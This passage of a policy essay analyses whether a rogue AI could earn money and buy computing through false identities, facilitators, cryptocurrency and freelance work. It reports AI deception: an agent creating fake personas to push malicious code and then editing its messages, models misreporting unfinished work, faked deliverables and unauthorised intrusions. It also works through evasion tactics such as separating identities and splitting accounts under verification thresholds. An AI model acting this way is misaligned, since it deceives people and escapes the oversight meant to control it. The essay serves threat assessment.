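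An AI that got a job might keep it longer than the North Koreans do, many of whom lose theirs because they miss meetings or struggle with English. A capable AI could assign a separate copy of itself to each employer, and each copy would attend every meeting and write fluently. This would remove some of the warning signs that employers look for, but others might be stronger. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States issued with several allies in July, tells platforms to watch for accounts that stay logged in for unusually long periods or record unnaturally high working hours. An AI that worked around the clock would look much like this. It could keep ordinary hours instead, but it would lose some income from that account.

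Fewer people would also be looking for an AI, at least at first. US sanctions law can penalise a company for paying a North Korean even if the company didn't know who he was, so employers have a legal reason to look for North Koreans in particular. A client that unknowingly hires an AI doesn't face the same sanctions risk. *How to Count AIs* proposes a duty to verify, but it wouldn't cover that case either. But an employer that searches for laptop farms will find one whether a North Korean or an AI is using it.

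The North Korean case is therefore good evidence that an unaccountable party can get many remote jobs with paid human help. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could do so alone, because even the North Koreans seem to need facilitators when an employer checks carefully.

### Tests on AI systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released *RepliBench* in 2025. The benchmark contains 20 evaluations of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet and stay out of human control. In one, a model had to pass a simple, simulated KYC identity check by itself. AISI tested seven leading models, and they failed this evaluation completely. The same generation of models did well at renting computers through providers' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. AISI concluded that a rogue AI would face significant barriers in the traditional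 financial system unless it had human help.

AISI expected later models to do much better, since image generation had already improved between the tests and their publication. The 2025 models are now well behind the best available, so their failure is weak evidence of what a rogue AI could do today. The results may also have understated what those models could do at the time, because across the benchmark some models refused tasks after detecting that the environment was simulated, and others reported finishing work they hadn't started. But the check was simple, and a model that passed it once would still have to satisfy an employer who kept checking for months.

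An AI's ability to pass such checks matters less if facilitators are easy to find, because it can pay one 10–15% of its earnings to pass them, as the North Koreans do. An AI that can pass them itself keeps that money and doesn't have to depend on someone who might betray it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, offers more recent evidence on whether an AI would invent people to get what it wanted. It describes a test in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

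In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

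No developer or tester had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent deceived people to complete its task, and that a mistake in some of the instructions made matters worse by leading agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. It is unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote on his blog that he found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so we can't infer from the test how often this would happen elsewhere.

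AISI was running the agent and shut it down within an hour of noticing the problem, so it wasn't a rogue AI. It also didn't have to prove who it was, because people can contribute to open-source projects under a username. Its false identities only had to convince a maintainer who was judging the code and the accounts recommending it, but they failed. However, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

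The Mythos 5 agent's attempt also lasted only about a day and a half, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before planting the xz Utils backdoor. The agent was a stranger asking for a favour, and those vouching for it were strangers too.

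## Whether payment and computing providers can cut off an unaccountable worker

A rogue AI that finds work still has to receive its pay and use it to buy computing power before its next server bill is due. Payment and computing providers, like employers, can ask who it is and refuse its business. If few companies provide a service that many illicit operations need, that service is a chokepoint, and refusal there can stop operations that got past every employer.

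The AI in the earlier examples earns $5,000 a month. A client who hires it directly will probably pay by bank transfer, and a client who finds it on a freelance marketplace will pay the marketplace. Either way, the money usually ends up in a bank account. Banks have to verify their customers, so the AI needs a facilitator or a false identity that passes the check. The account holder then pays the AI's server bills or buys cryptocurrency for it. Finally, a company with physical machines takes $3,000 to run the AI for another month.

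| Company | What it can do | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplace | Close the worker's account and hold back earnings | The worker's job history and login times, and often identity documents |
| Bank | Refuse an account, delay a transfer or freeze a balance | The account holder's verified identity and who pays them |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Refuse to swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency, or freeze what it holds | Where the customer's money comes from and which addresses it goes to |
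| Computing provider | Refuse a customer or switch off the machines | Who pays, how much computing they use and where the machines are |

Only the computing provider can stop the AI immediately. A payment provider can take the money it holds for the AI, but the AI keeps running until it misses a payment for its servers. If it has saved $2,000 a month for a year and keeps those savings where the payment provider can't reach them, it can pay for eight more months of servers after its income stops.

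### The banks behind spam

The best evidence for a payment chokepoint comes from a study of junk email, *Click Trajectories* (2011). Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues wanted to know which companies a spammer depends on and which would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They focused on sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to trace the payments.

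One of their examples is an email advertising Viagra, which a network of hijacked computers sent on 27 October. The seller had registered the shop's web address through a Russian company nine days earlier. A machine in China directed visitors to the shop's pages on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page was on a third machine in Turkey. The customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

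The sellers spread their operations over much of the world but used few banks. Levchenko and colleagues obtained transaction details for 76 purchases, and only 13 banks had received the money. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Web address registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company, NauNet, having registered almost 40% of the advertised addresses. But Levchenko and colleagues thought closing addresses was a poor way to stop spam, because a seller could buy new ones for under $1 each. Sellers could also replace a web server easily, since thousands of companies offered hosting and basic service cost as little as $30 a month.

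Banks were much harder to replace. The sellers needed to accept Visa or Mastercard to reach most Western customers, and few banks would knowingly handle such risky business. Opening a merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, usually took days or weeks. Some payment companies would let a seller use an account in the company's name, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that could do this in less than five days. These companies also held back some of the seller's money in case of problems.

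A shop that lost its bank therefore missed sales while it looked for another, and also had to pay for a new account. This combined cost is a better test of a chokepoint than market share alone. It also explains why a seller might worry about losing one bank but not a hundred web addresses.

The 95% figure is an estimate of how much of the business could be interrupted, perhaps only temporarily, if three banks refused to handle it. Levchenko and colleagues did not test this by closing any accounts. They assumed that all the websites selling for the same organisation used the same bank, which was true of their purchases with two small exceptions. They continued placing orders for four months after the study and found that many organisations were still using their old banks, but many others had switched. Changing banks was evidently possible, though slow and expensive.

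Visa could already fine a bank heavily for disguising what a risky merchant sold, and Levchenko and colleagues think this may be why most transactions carried accurate labels. All of the software purchases appeared as computer software, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases as pharmacy sales. But the threat of a fine hadn't persuaded the banks to drop these illegal businesses, and Levchenko and colleagues concluded that the pressure at the time was too weak to stop the trade.

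The card system also gave sellers a reason to deliver. Few customers would have tried to sue a pharmacy they had found through spam, but those who paid and received nothing could ask their banks to reverse the payment. Too many reversals would endanger the pharmacy's relationship with its payment processors, and it would also lose repeat orders. A payment provider can therefore deter a party that no court can reach, as long as that party wants to keep getting paid.

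### How wages differ from a spam shop's takings

A rogue AI working as a programmer needs only one client to send money to one ordinary bank account, which thousands of banks offer, so it doesn't need a merchant account. The payment looks like any other freelancer's, and if a facilitator opened the account, the name on it is real. There is no obvious reason for most rogue AIs' wages to pass through just three banks. In the North Korean case that ended in prison sentences in April, US shell companies received wages from employers for about three years.

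Spam sellers were also much easier to investigate. They advertised to everyone, so anybody could order pills and see which bank took the money. An AI that claims to be human doesn't advertise what it is, and a bank can't tell from a monthly transfer whether the account holder did the work. The bank usually has to wait for an employer or the police to notice something wrong. Nisos learned more by pretending to hire an applicant, but it already suspected that applicant.

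By the time an employer complains to the bank, there may be little money left to freeze. Suppose wages arrive on the first of the month and the facilitator passes them on four days later. If the complaint is equally likely to reach the bank on any day, it would catch that month's pay only about 13% of the time. A freeze is more likely to catch money if the worker leaves savings in the account, but an AI would have good reason not to trust a facilitator with them. The problem is more urgent with a large theft. The Arup fraud lasted for days, which gave the fraudsters time to move money that had arrived early on.

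Freelance marketplaces are a more promising place to cut off an unaccountable worker. A marketplace can compare thousands of workers. It can also hold earnings until the client is satisfied, which gives it money to freeze. But it has no power over an AI that a client hires directly.

Losing an account could still hurt an AI badly. Suppose a bank freezes a month's pay and the AI needs another month to find a new account. Its servers cost $6,000 over those two months, as much as it saves in three months. The AI could run for fewer hours, but its client would soon notice that the work was late.

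### Whether cryptocurrency removes the need for a name

An AI could avoid the bank if its client paid in cryptocurrency. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider an AI that earns its own money, buys its own computing and carries on even if the person who launched it loses interest. They think such systems could appear soon. A cryptocurrency wallet is central to their argument because whoever holds its secret key can spend the money in it. Opening a wallet requires neither a bank nor proof of identity.

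Qu and colleagues claim that the basic rules of a cryptocurrency's network give nobody a way to disable a wallet. They also point to companies that already accept cryptocurrency for language model access or rented computers, and to new payment systems that let software pay bills without a person approving each one. If the client pays in cryptocurrency and the server company accepts it, the AI can receive and spend its wages without using a bank.

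In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues write that people can create cryptocurrency accounts and move money without registering or identifying themselves, but that cryptocurrency has not yet gained much ground in payments. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency and AI, and call for research into which of these dangers are realistic and what countermeasures would work.

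The lack of ordinary users matters because a wallet is only useful to a worker whose client will pay into it. Most companies pay contractors in ordinary money, which someone then has to exchange for cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, which classifies businesses that exchange cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not ordinary people who hold it. The regulatory burden therefore falls on the exchange business. An AI paid in dollars needs either to use such a business or to have a facilitator use one on its behalf.

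The income in Qu and colleagues' examples mostly comes through companies that could block it. They cite an AI agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week from a platform that pays for content. They also cite research in which agents attempted freelance projects from the marketplace Upwork. A platform or marketplace can close an AI's account before any money reaches its wallet. Even if the money arrived, $200 a week would cover less than a third of the example AI's server bill.

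Paying in cryptocurrency is also worse for the client, because the payments are irreversible. Someone who bought fake Viagra with a credit card in 2010 could ask for the money back, but a company that sends an unknown programmer $5,000 in cryptocurrency has no such protection. The company might agree to pay after the work is done, or use a marketplace that holds the money until then, but a careful client would still wonder why the programmer refused a bank transfer. An AI that insists on cryptocurrency to avoid a bank's checks may therefore lose the job.

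Companies can freeze some cryptocurrencies too. An AI worker with regular bills would probably prefer a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The issuers of the two largest stablecoins, Tether and Circle, can freeze the tokens at a particular address. The AI would still have its secret key, but it couldn't spend the tokens. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but its price might fall by a tenth between the day the AI is paid and the day its server bill is due.

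The issuer has to know which address belongs to the AI before it can freeze the funds. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment, so a single known payment can lead an investigator to others. The damage from a freeze also depends on whether the AI's copies share a wallet. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement where all the copies share a wallet with their developer, who can stop them from growing by withdrawing the funds. Freezing a shared wallet would have the same effect. If each copy has its own wallet, they don't all run out of money at once, but a copy that earns too little one month can't count on the others' earnings.

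Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an AI tied to one host stops when somebody shuts that host down, however much money it has. In their account, it becomes hard to stop only once it can set up new copies faster than people remove them. So cryptocurrency helps an AI that can get paid in it and can find someone to sell it computing, but sellers can still refuse.

### Whether anyone can stop an AI from renting computers

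Segerie (2024) argues in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that an AI able to pay for computing could become nearly impossible to remove. If a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large AI models, costs $1 an hour to rent, an AI that can reliably earn $1 an hour can support itself on one. If it earns more, it can pay for copies, which can also earn money.

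Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually. He compares the survivors to an endemic virus, which persists without spreading to everybody. He thinks restarting every machine at the big cloud companies wouldn't be enough, because a copy could lie dormant on a private computer and spread again from there. If an AI could also adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown, he puts the probability of an irreversible, gradual loss of human control at 60%. This is a personal estimate, not one derived from data.

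At $1 an hour, a GPU costs about $730 a month, so the example AI with a $3,000 server bill is renting about four of them. A very capable model might need far more. If its weights take up 5 terabytes and each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, the AI would need 63 GPUs just to hold the weights, at about $46,000 a month. Those GPUs could run many copies at once, so each copy might be cheap, but the AI would have to be a large customer from the first day because it couldn't start with one copy on four GPUs.

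A computing provider has commercial reasons to know who is spending $46,000 a month, if only to sell them more. An AI whose spending grew into the millions would have to deceive tax authorities and the police as well as salespeople. On this view, authorities might struggle to stop an AI from making money through crime, but they could make it hard for the AI to spend that money openly on computing.

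This assumes that powerful models stay large. If developers fit the same abilities into a tenth of the memory, the AI would need only 7 GPUs and would look like any small software company. Segerie worries about models that anyone can download partly because many people would work to make them cheaper to run, without intending to help a rogue AI.

The number of sellers is a more immediate difficulty. Many companies in many countries rent out GPUs, and many other people own them. Sellers have little reason to turn away a paying customer who would mostly harm other people, and stricter rules in one country would send some of the business abroad. Governments might not try very hard to cooperate until a rogue AI had done serious damage, because one that paid its bills and seemed to run a small design business might not seem urgent.

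In the spam study, servers were among the easiest things to replace and banks among the hardest. Computing for AI is probably harder to replace than those servers but easier than the banks. A rack of GPUs costs far more than web hosting did in 2010, and fewer companies have one to rent out. But the rental market has no equivalent of Visa or Mastercard, which could threaten almost every bank that served the spam shops. In AISI's 2025 tests, renting computers was easier for AI models than passing an identity check.

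Providers therefore probably couldn't shut a rogue AI out of computing completely, at least if it were as capable as a skilled human. Limiting its size is much more realistic. Even if the owners of 95% of the world's GPUs refused to serve rogue AIs and enforced this perfectly, an AI that needed 63 GPUs could still look for them among the remaining 5%. But an AI that wanted as many GPUs as a leading developer has might need most of that 5%, and other customers using those GPUs would notice the shortage and rising prices.

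Cutting off 95% of the spam trade would have been a great success, because the harm from spam depends mostly on its volume. The remaining 5% could matter a great deal with a rogue AI, since a single installation might be enough to gain one client's trust and steal $1 million. A single installation would be much less useful for developing new AI models in competition with companies that have thousands of times as much computing. Those companies would normally get further ahead each year, but the rogue AI might start to catch up if governments made them pause because AI had become too dangerous. A government able to enforce such a pause could probably also make it harder for a rogue AI to buy computing, but it would have to find the AI's suppliers as well as the companies it already knew about.

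### Checking who buys computing

Banks verify their customers because the law requires it. Where computing providers have no such duty, each decides how thoroughly to check its customers, and the one that checks least is the most useful to a rogue AI. A common legal duty would reduce these differences, and lawmakers could spare most honest customers the checks by applying the duty only to large customers.

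Suppose a rule required a check on every customer that spends more than $10,000 a month on computing. The example AI spends $3,000, so the rule wouldn't affect it. A hundred copies would spend $300,000 a month. Three could share an account without exceeding the limit, so the hundred would need 34 accounts to avoid the check, each with its own name and means of payment. The AI with 5 terabytes of weights would have more trouble dividing its $46,000 bill, because its GPUs have to exchange data constantly and work best side by side. A provider that noticed several small customers' machines exchanging data mostly with one another would find it odd.

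A limit like this could therefore hold back growth without stopping a small AI. If lawmakers lowered it to $1,000, they would cover the small AI too, along with many more honest customers.

Even a perfect identity check might identify only a facilitator, and the provider still wouldn't know what was running on its machines. Often it can't inspect the customer's program. Allen and colleagues describe hardware that can conceal a customer's program and data, which a hospital or bank might want for legitimate reasons. The provider then has to judge the customer by their identity, payments and use of the machines, much as an employer has to judge a remote worker without seeing them.

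The check is still useful, because the police can ask the facilitator what such a large and continuing bill is for. A computing provider that uncovers a rogue AI can switch off every copy on its machines the same day, while an employer can end only one job and perhaps deprive the AI of a month's pay.

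## Whether a rogue AI can replace lost accounts faster than they are found

A computing provider can switch off every copy of a rogue AI on its machines, and a bank can close its account, but the AI can keep operating if it has copies and accounts elsewhere. North Korean IT workers keep working in this way, constantly switching accounts because providers ban the old ones. A rogue AI could do the same as long as its remaining jobs paid for replacements and it could set them up as fast as it lost the originals.

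### Revenue and replacement

Qu and colleagues turn these two requirements into conditions. They describe a series of levels, starting with an agent that relies on a human sponsor for money and accounts. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds and expects its revenue to cover its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}.$$

$R$ is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a week, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average it can expect. $C_{\text{op}}$ is its total operating cost over the same period, which has five parts:

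- the cost of inference, meaning running the model itself
- fees for outside tools and other companies' models
- rent for servers and storage
- transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments
- the cost of failed attempts and of trying again

An agent at this level still depends on a single host. It reaches the third level when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which new working copies appear, and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which people remove existing ones. At the fourth level, the agent can also change its methods when platforms change their rules. Qu and colleagues mostly have in mind agents that pursue a goal their developer chose, but a rogue AI would have to meet the same conditions.

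A rogue AI working remotely can replace a copy much more easily than a job. It might start a new copy within an hour, but the copy earns nothing until somebody hires it under a new name. The five operating costs also don't include a separate item for false documents, a facilitator's fee or wages that a bank has frozen. The second condition therefore makes more sense when applied to paying accounts than to copies.

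How many accounts a rogue AI loses each month depends on how many it has, as well as how long each one lasts. Suppose it can set up two new accounts a month, and each lasts six months on average. Its total will level off at about 12, where it loses two a month. If employers and banks cut the average life to three months, the total will level off at about six. In this case, faster detection shrinks the operation but doesn't end it. To keep growing, the AI has to add more accounts each month as its total rises, which it could do if it reinvests its profits.

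### When a false job pays for itself

Suppose a rogue AI spends $9,000 to get one job under a false name, including the cost of documents, failed applications and recruiting a facilitator. The job pays $6,000 a month. The AI spreads its server bill over several jobs, so this one costs $1,000 a month to run. The AI makes $5,000 a month from the job and recovers the $9,000 in 1.8 months. If the job lasts six months, the AI makes $21,000 overall, but it loses $4,000 if the employer discovers the deception after one month. If the facilitator also took 15% of the wages, the AI would need 2.2 months to break even.

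In this example, the two conditions are the same. Each job makes a profit of $5,000 a month and a new one costs $9,000, so each job pays for 0.56 of a new job a month. The AI can replace its losses if it loses fewer than 0.56 jobs a month for each job it holds, which means they last more than 1.8 months on average. If they last six months on average, profits could pay for doubling the number of jobs in under two months, though the AI would probably run short of something else first, such as willing facilitators.

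Real employers take different amounts of time to discover impostors. The next table assumes that an employer has the same chance of discovering the worker each month, and that any discovery comes just before payday and leads the employer to refuse to pay.

| Chance of discovery each month | Average number of months paid | Average profit per job | Still employed after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
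| 10% | 9 | $35,000 | 53% |
| 20% | 4 | $10,000 | 26% |
| 33% | 2 | $0 | 9% |
| 50% | 1 | –$5,000 | 2% |

At a 33% monthly chance of discovery, the AI only breaks even on the work, although about one impostor in eleven still has the job after six months. Vetting can therefore make false employment unprofitable without catching every impostor at hiring. The 33% figure assumes that the employer withholds the final month's pay. If the AI kept that pay, the break-even chance would rise to about 56%.

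Screening before the job starts raises the AI's cost of getting hired. If a stricter interview makes the AI need twice as many attempts for each job, and each attempt costs the same, that cost rises from $9,000 to $18,000 and the break-even point moves to 3.6 months. An employer that rejects an impostor may only send it to the next company, but if many employers reject impostors, each job costs the AI more to get.

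An AI that wants the job in order to steal might accept a loss on wages. With a 50% chance of discovery each month, about one impostor in 16 lasts four months. If the AI ends each attempt by then, it loses an average of about $5,250 per attempt before any theft, so the plan would be profitable if each impostor that lasted four months then stole more than $84,000. But the AI would first need enough money to pay for a long run of failures.

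All these figures are invented, and the real ones could easily be several times higher or lower. The North Korean group that US prosecutors indicted in Ohio allegedly earned about $43,000 per company, or roughly seven months' pay at $6,000 a month. If getting each job cost the group about $9,000, it earned well over what it needed to break even.

### Ten identities instead of one

The single false identity in the earlier example had a 31% chance of getting through 11 checks, each with a 10% chance of discovery. If a rogue AI runs ten such identities and the discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

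$$1-(1-0.9^{11})^{10} \approx 98\%.$$

On average, about three of the ten succeed. Checks that would stop most individual impostors do little to constrain an AI that can make several attempts.

Linked detection reverses this. If the ten identities go through the checks in step, and the discovery of any one exposes them all, the AI has to pass all 110 checks. Its chance of doing so is $0.9^{110}$, or about 0.001%. It would do far better with a single identity.

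A careful AI would try to separate its identities, as a spy network separates its members. If it ran ten identities as five pairs, linked only within each pair, the chance that at least one pair escaped detection would be about 40%, compared with 0.6% for two groups of five. So even small groups are dangerous for the AI. But full separation would require ten facilitators, ten bank accounts and ten sets of devices, and the AI would lose the savings from sharing them. The facilitators in the April case each served many companies, which saved money but meant that each search of a facilitator's home could expose many jobs.

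The 0.001% figure also holds only if somebody follows up every discovery. Most employers who become suspicious of a worker want only to get rid of him. If only one discovery in ten leads to an investigation that exposes the other identities, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 48%. An employer that quietly dismisses an impostor protects itself, but other employers lose most of the benefit of linked detection. Reporting the case would take time and might embarrass the employer, so it has little reason to report unless the law requires it.

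Some connections between identities can even help the AI. Suppose all ten use the same kind of forged passport, which the checks either recognise or don't. The ten then pass or fail together, so there is a 31% chance that they all get through. The average number of successes is still about three, as it would be if each identity passed or failed independently.

### Whether copies give one another away

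Copies of one AI could be easier to link to one another than human workers, because they might use the same odd phrases or make the same coding mistakes. A trick question that fools one copy would probably fool many of the others, whereas two human impostors might answer it differently. Nisos's question about an imaginary hurricane would be a good test, since an employer could ask it of every applicant who claimed to live in Florida.

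A captured copy could also reveal more than an arrested person would. Qu and colleagues explain that a new copy needs the existing copy's keys, instructions and memory to take over its work. An investigator who obtained these from a server might find the names and accounts that other copies were using. A human worker can refuse to talk, and may never have known his colleagues' real names. The AI could protect itself by encrypting its records and giving each copy only what it needed, but the copies would then be less able to take over one another's work.

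A shared writing style is weaker evidence that accounts are linked than it seems, because many honest people use the same models. Recorded Future watched North Korean workers read out a chatbot's answers in interviews, and honest applicants presumably do this too. If the rogue AI were a copy of a popular model, its phrases would match those of thousands of ordinary freelancers. An unreleased model would be easier to recognise if its developer shared samples of its writing with marketplaces.

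Copies can also learn from one another's mistakes. An agent at Qu and colleagues' fourth level watches for bans and falling profits, tests a change to its methods and then adopts it. If one copy lost its job over a mistake, the others could stop making it the same day. Human crews also warn one another, but people find it harder to change their habits. But if every copy adopts the same new method, they all share its weaknesses.

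Most of the evidence on whether finding one account leads to others comes from human crews, such as those that Nisos and Recorded Future traced. These investigations succeeded because people shared equipment or worked together, and copies of an AI that shared facilitators would leave similar links. The cases are little help in estimating how often an employer could recognise a second copy from its behaviour alone.

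False identities are easier to connect to each other when they work towards the same goal. In AISI's test, the public warning about the Mythos 5 agent's code also gave the maintainer a reason to doubt every account that recommended the code. Ten copies doing unrelated work for ten companies wouldn't be connected in this way. An AI that uses its identities only to earn wages can therefore keep them further apart than one that needs them to cooperate.

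### Whether an AI can do the work

How fast a rogue AI can replace lost accounts matters only if it can earn money with them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether AI can do paid freelance work. It was a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, including animations, product designs, building plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

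In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives the client's instructions and any files it needs, and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs lists poor quality as the most common fault, followed by incomplete work such as cut-off videos or missing files. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a new record of 15.8%, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% on the ranking of 10 November 2026,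 followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%.

Some of this improvement comes from better working conditions. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But a rogue AI could give itself most of these, so the later scores are a better guide to what it could do.

The scores don't show whether the work would be profitable. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that passes 15.8% of projects regardless of price, and is paid only for those, would earn an average of $100 per attempt. At 41.3%, the November success rate, it would earn $261. But most projects pay much less than the average, and at that rate the agent would earn an average of only $83 per attempt on projects at the median price of $200. So if it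 spent $150 on every attempt, it would make money overall, mainly from the expensive projects, but lose money on a typical one.

These estimates are rough. Most projects probably cost less than the $150 limit, and an AI that had taken its own weights would pay for computers instead of paying a developer's prices to use the model. Success may also depend on a project's price, although the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The automation rate also covers only part of revenue, and Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field lacked comprehensive tests measuring both revenue and operating cost.

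### What the tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects to complete, so they don't have to win the work, and the test involves no bans, frozen payments or facilitators who keep the wages. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and their record presumably helped them win new ones. A rogue AI with a new account would have no such record and would also have to pass identity checks and wait to be paid.

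Failures would hurt the AI more in a real marketplace than in the test, because they could shorten the life of its account as well as reduce its revenue. An agent that accepted 30 projects a month and passed 41% of them would disappoint about 18 clients a month. Some would leave bad reviews or demand refunds, and the marketplace might close the account even if nobody suspected an AI was running it.

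A rogue AI could choose jobs it does well. Scale Labs found early successes in sound effects, separating voices from music, logos, advertisements, report writing and finding data. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything if it can make money in a narrow field, or only from time to time. But it has to know which jobs it can do. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents tend to overrate their own work, which is why the second agent helped.

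The AI might also get paid for work that the evaluators would reject. On one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid. Using AI to check the work wouldn't necessarily help. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Its designers had adjusted it to match human judgments of earlier models, and it was much too lenient with better ones.

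The test also excludes work that requires contact with the client and some programming that is hard to evaluate, such as back-end development. Back-end developers, like the contractor who maintains a company's payment code, work on the parts of a website or service that users don't see. Qu and colleagues expect remote software jobs to suit AI agents particularly well because clients can divide them into small tasks and check the results objectively. If they are right, the automation rate understates what a rogue AI could earn as a programmer.

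Brand and Burnham (2026) object in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in tests like this one are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to hold a demanding job for years. The objection matters less for a rogue AI that sells one logo after another, because freelance clients often want tasks of this kind done.

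To keep a job, the AI must also do the work well enough to satisfy its employer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Less demanding employers might keep such a worker for a while, as some did with North Korean programmers whose work was poor. At $6,000 a month, the AI in the example would recover its costs in less than two months.

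### Businesses that agents run

An AI could avoid employers by starting a business. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the newsletter's writer asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices.

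This is impressive work, but having a product and a price list doesn't mean the business has made any sales. Even if it met its $20,000 target, the money would pay for less than seven months of the example AI's servers.

Some agents have had their own money. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete. They say that most such agents rely on a single source of income, usually meme coins (cryptocurrencies that people buy largely because of a joke or a trend). A change in one platform's rules could end that income. The researchers also think there is still limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions.

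Any profit these agents make would also be hard to compare with a rogue AI's. The newsletter writer can open a bank account, sign a contract with a payment company and answer customers' complaints in his own name. A rogue AI selling the same service would need a facilitator to do this. If the payment company closed the account, the AI would stop receiving money from every subscriber at once. It could open another account under a new name, but it would have to explain to its existing customers why the business had changed hands, or start again without them.

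## Whether a rogue AI needs to be hired at all

A rogue AI can get money and access without persuading anybody new to trust it. It may already be at work in a sanctioned deployment, where the operator has vouched for it, or it may break into computers. Both sides of the argument have so far assumed that it has to win trust, either as a contractor who needs clients or as a business, run through a facilitator, that needs customers.

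Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using broke into the systems of at least five other organisations without the organisations' permission.

### An agent that its operator has vouched for

The AI company in the earlier example has passed its client's checks, signed a contract and bought insurance, so the client may let the agent change the payment code on its first day. A rogue AI with a false name might need months of small jobs to get the same access. A misaligned agent that works for a respectable operator doesn't need a false name, because everything the client checked is true.

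The agent decides whether to plant a flaw in the code, but the operator is liable for the damage. That liability gives the client good reason to feel reassured. Suppose a betrayal would cost the client $1 million, which the operator would have to repay, and would cost the operator another $4 million in lost business. The client has someone to sue, and the operator has $5 million at stake. None of that $5 million belongs to the agent, however. In the earlier inequality, $F$ and $L$ are now the operator's losses while $G$ is the agent's gain, so the client can learn little about what the agent will do by comparing them.

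An employer's liability doesn't deter a human employee either, but she can lose her own job and go to prison. An agent can lose only its aims, if the operator retrains it, and the things that serve them, such as its access and computing power. It may care a great deal about losing these, or it may not care, like Bostrom's AI that expects a successor with similar goals. Either way, the operator's liability affects the agent only through what the operator does to watch and stop it.

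Operators can watch an agent far more closely than an employer can watch a person. They can record every action, test the agent thousands of times before any client uses it, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. If they stop the agent before it gains anything, it doesn't matter whether the agent fears punishment.

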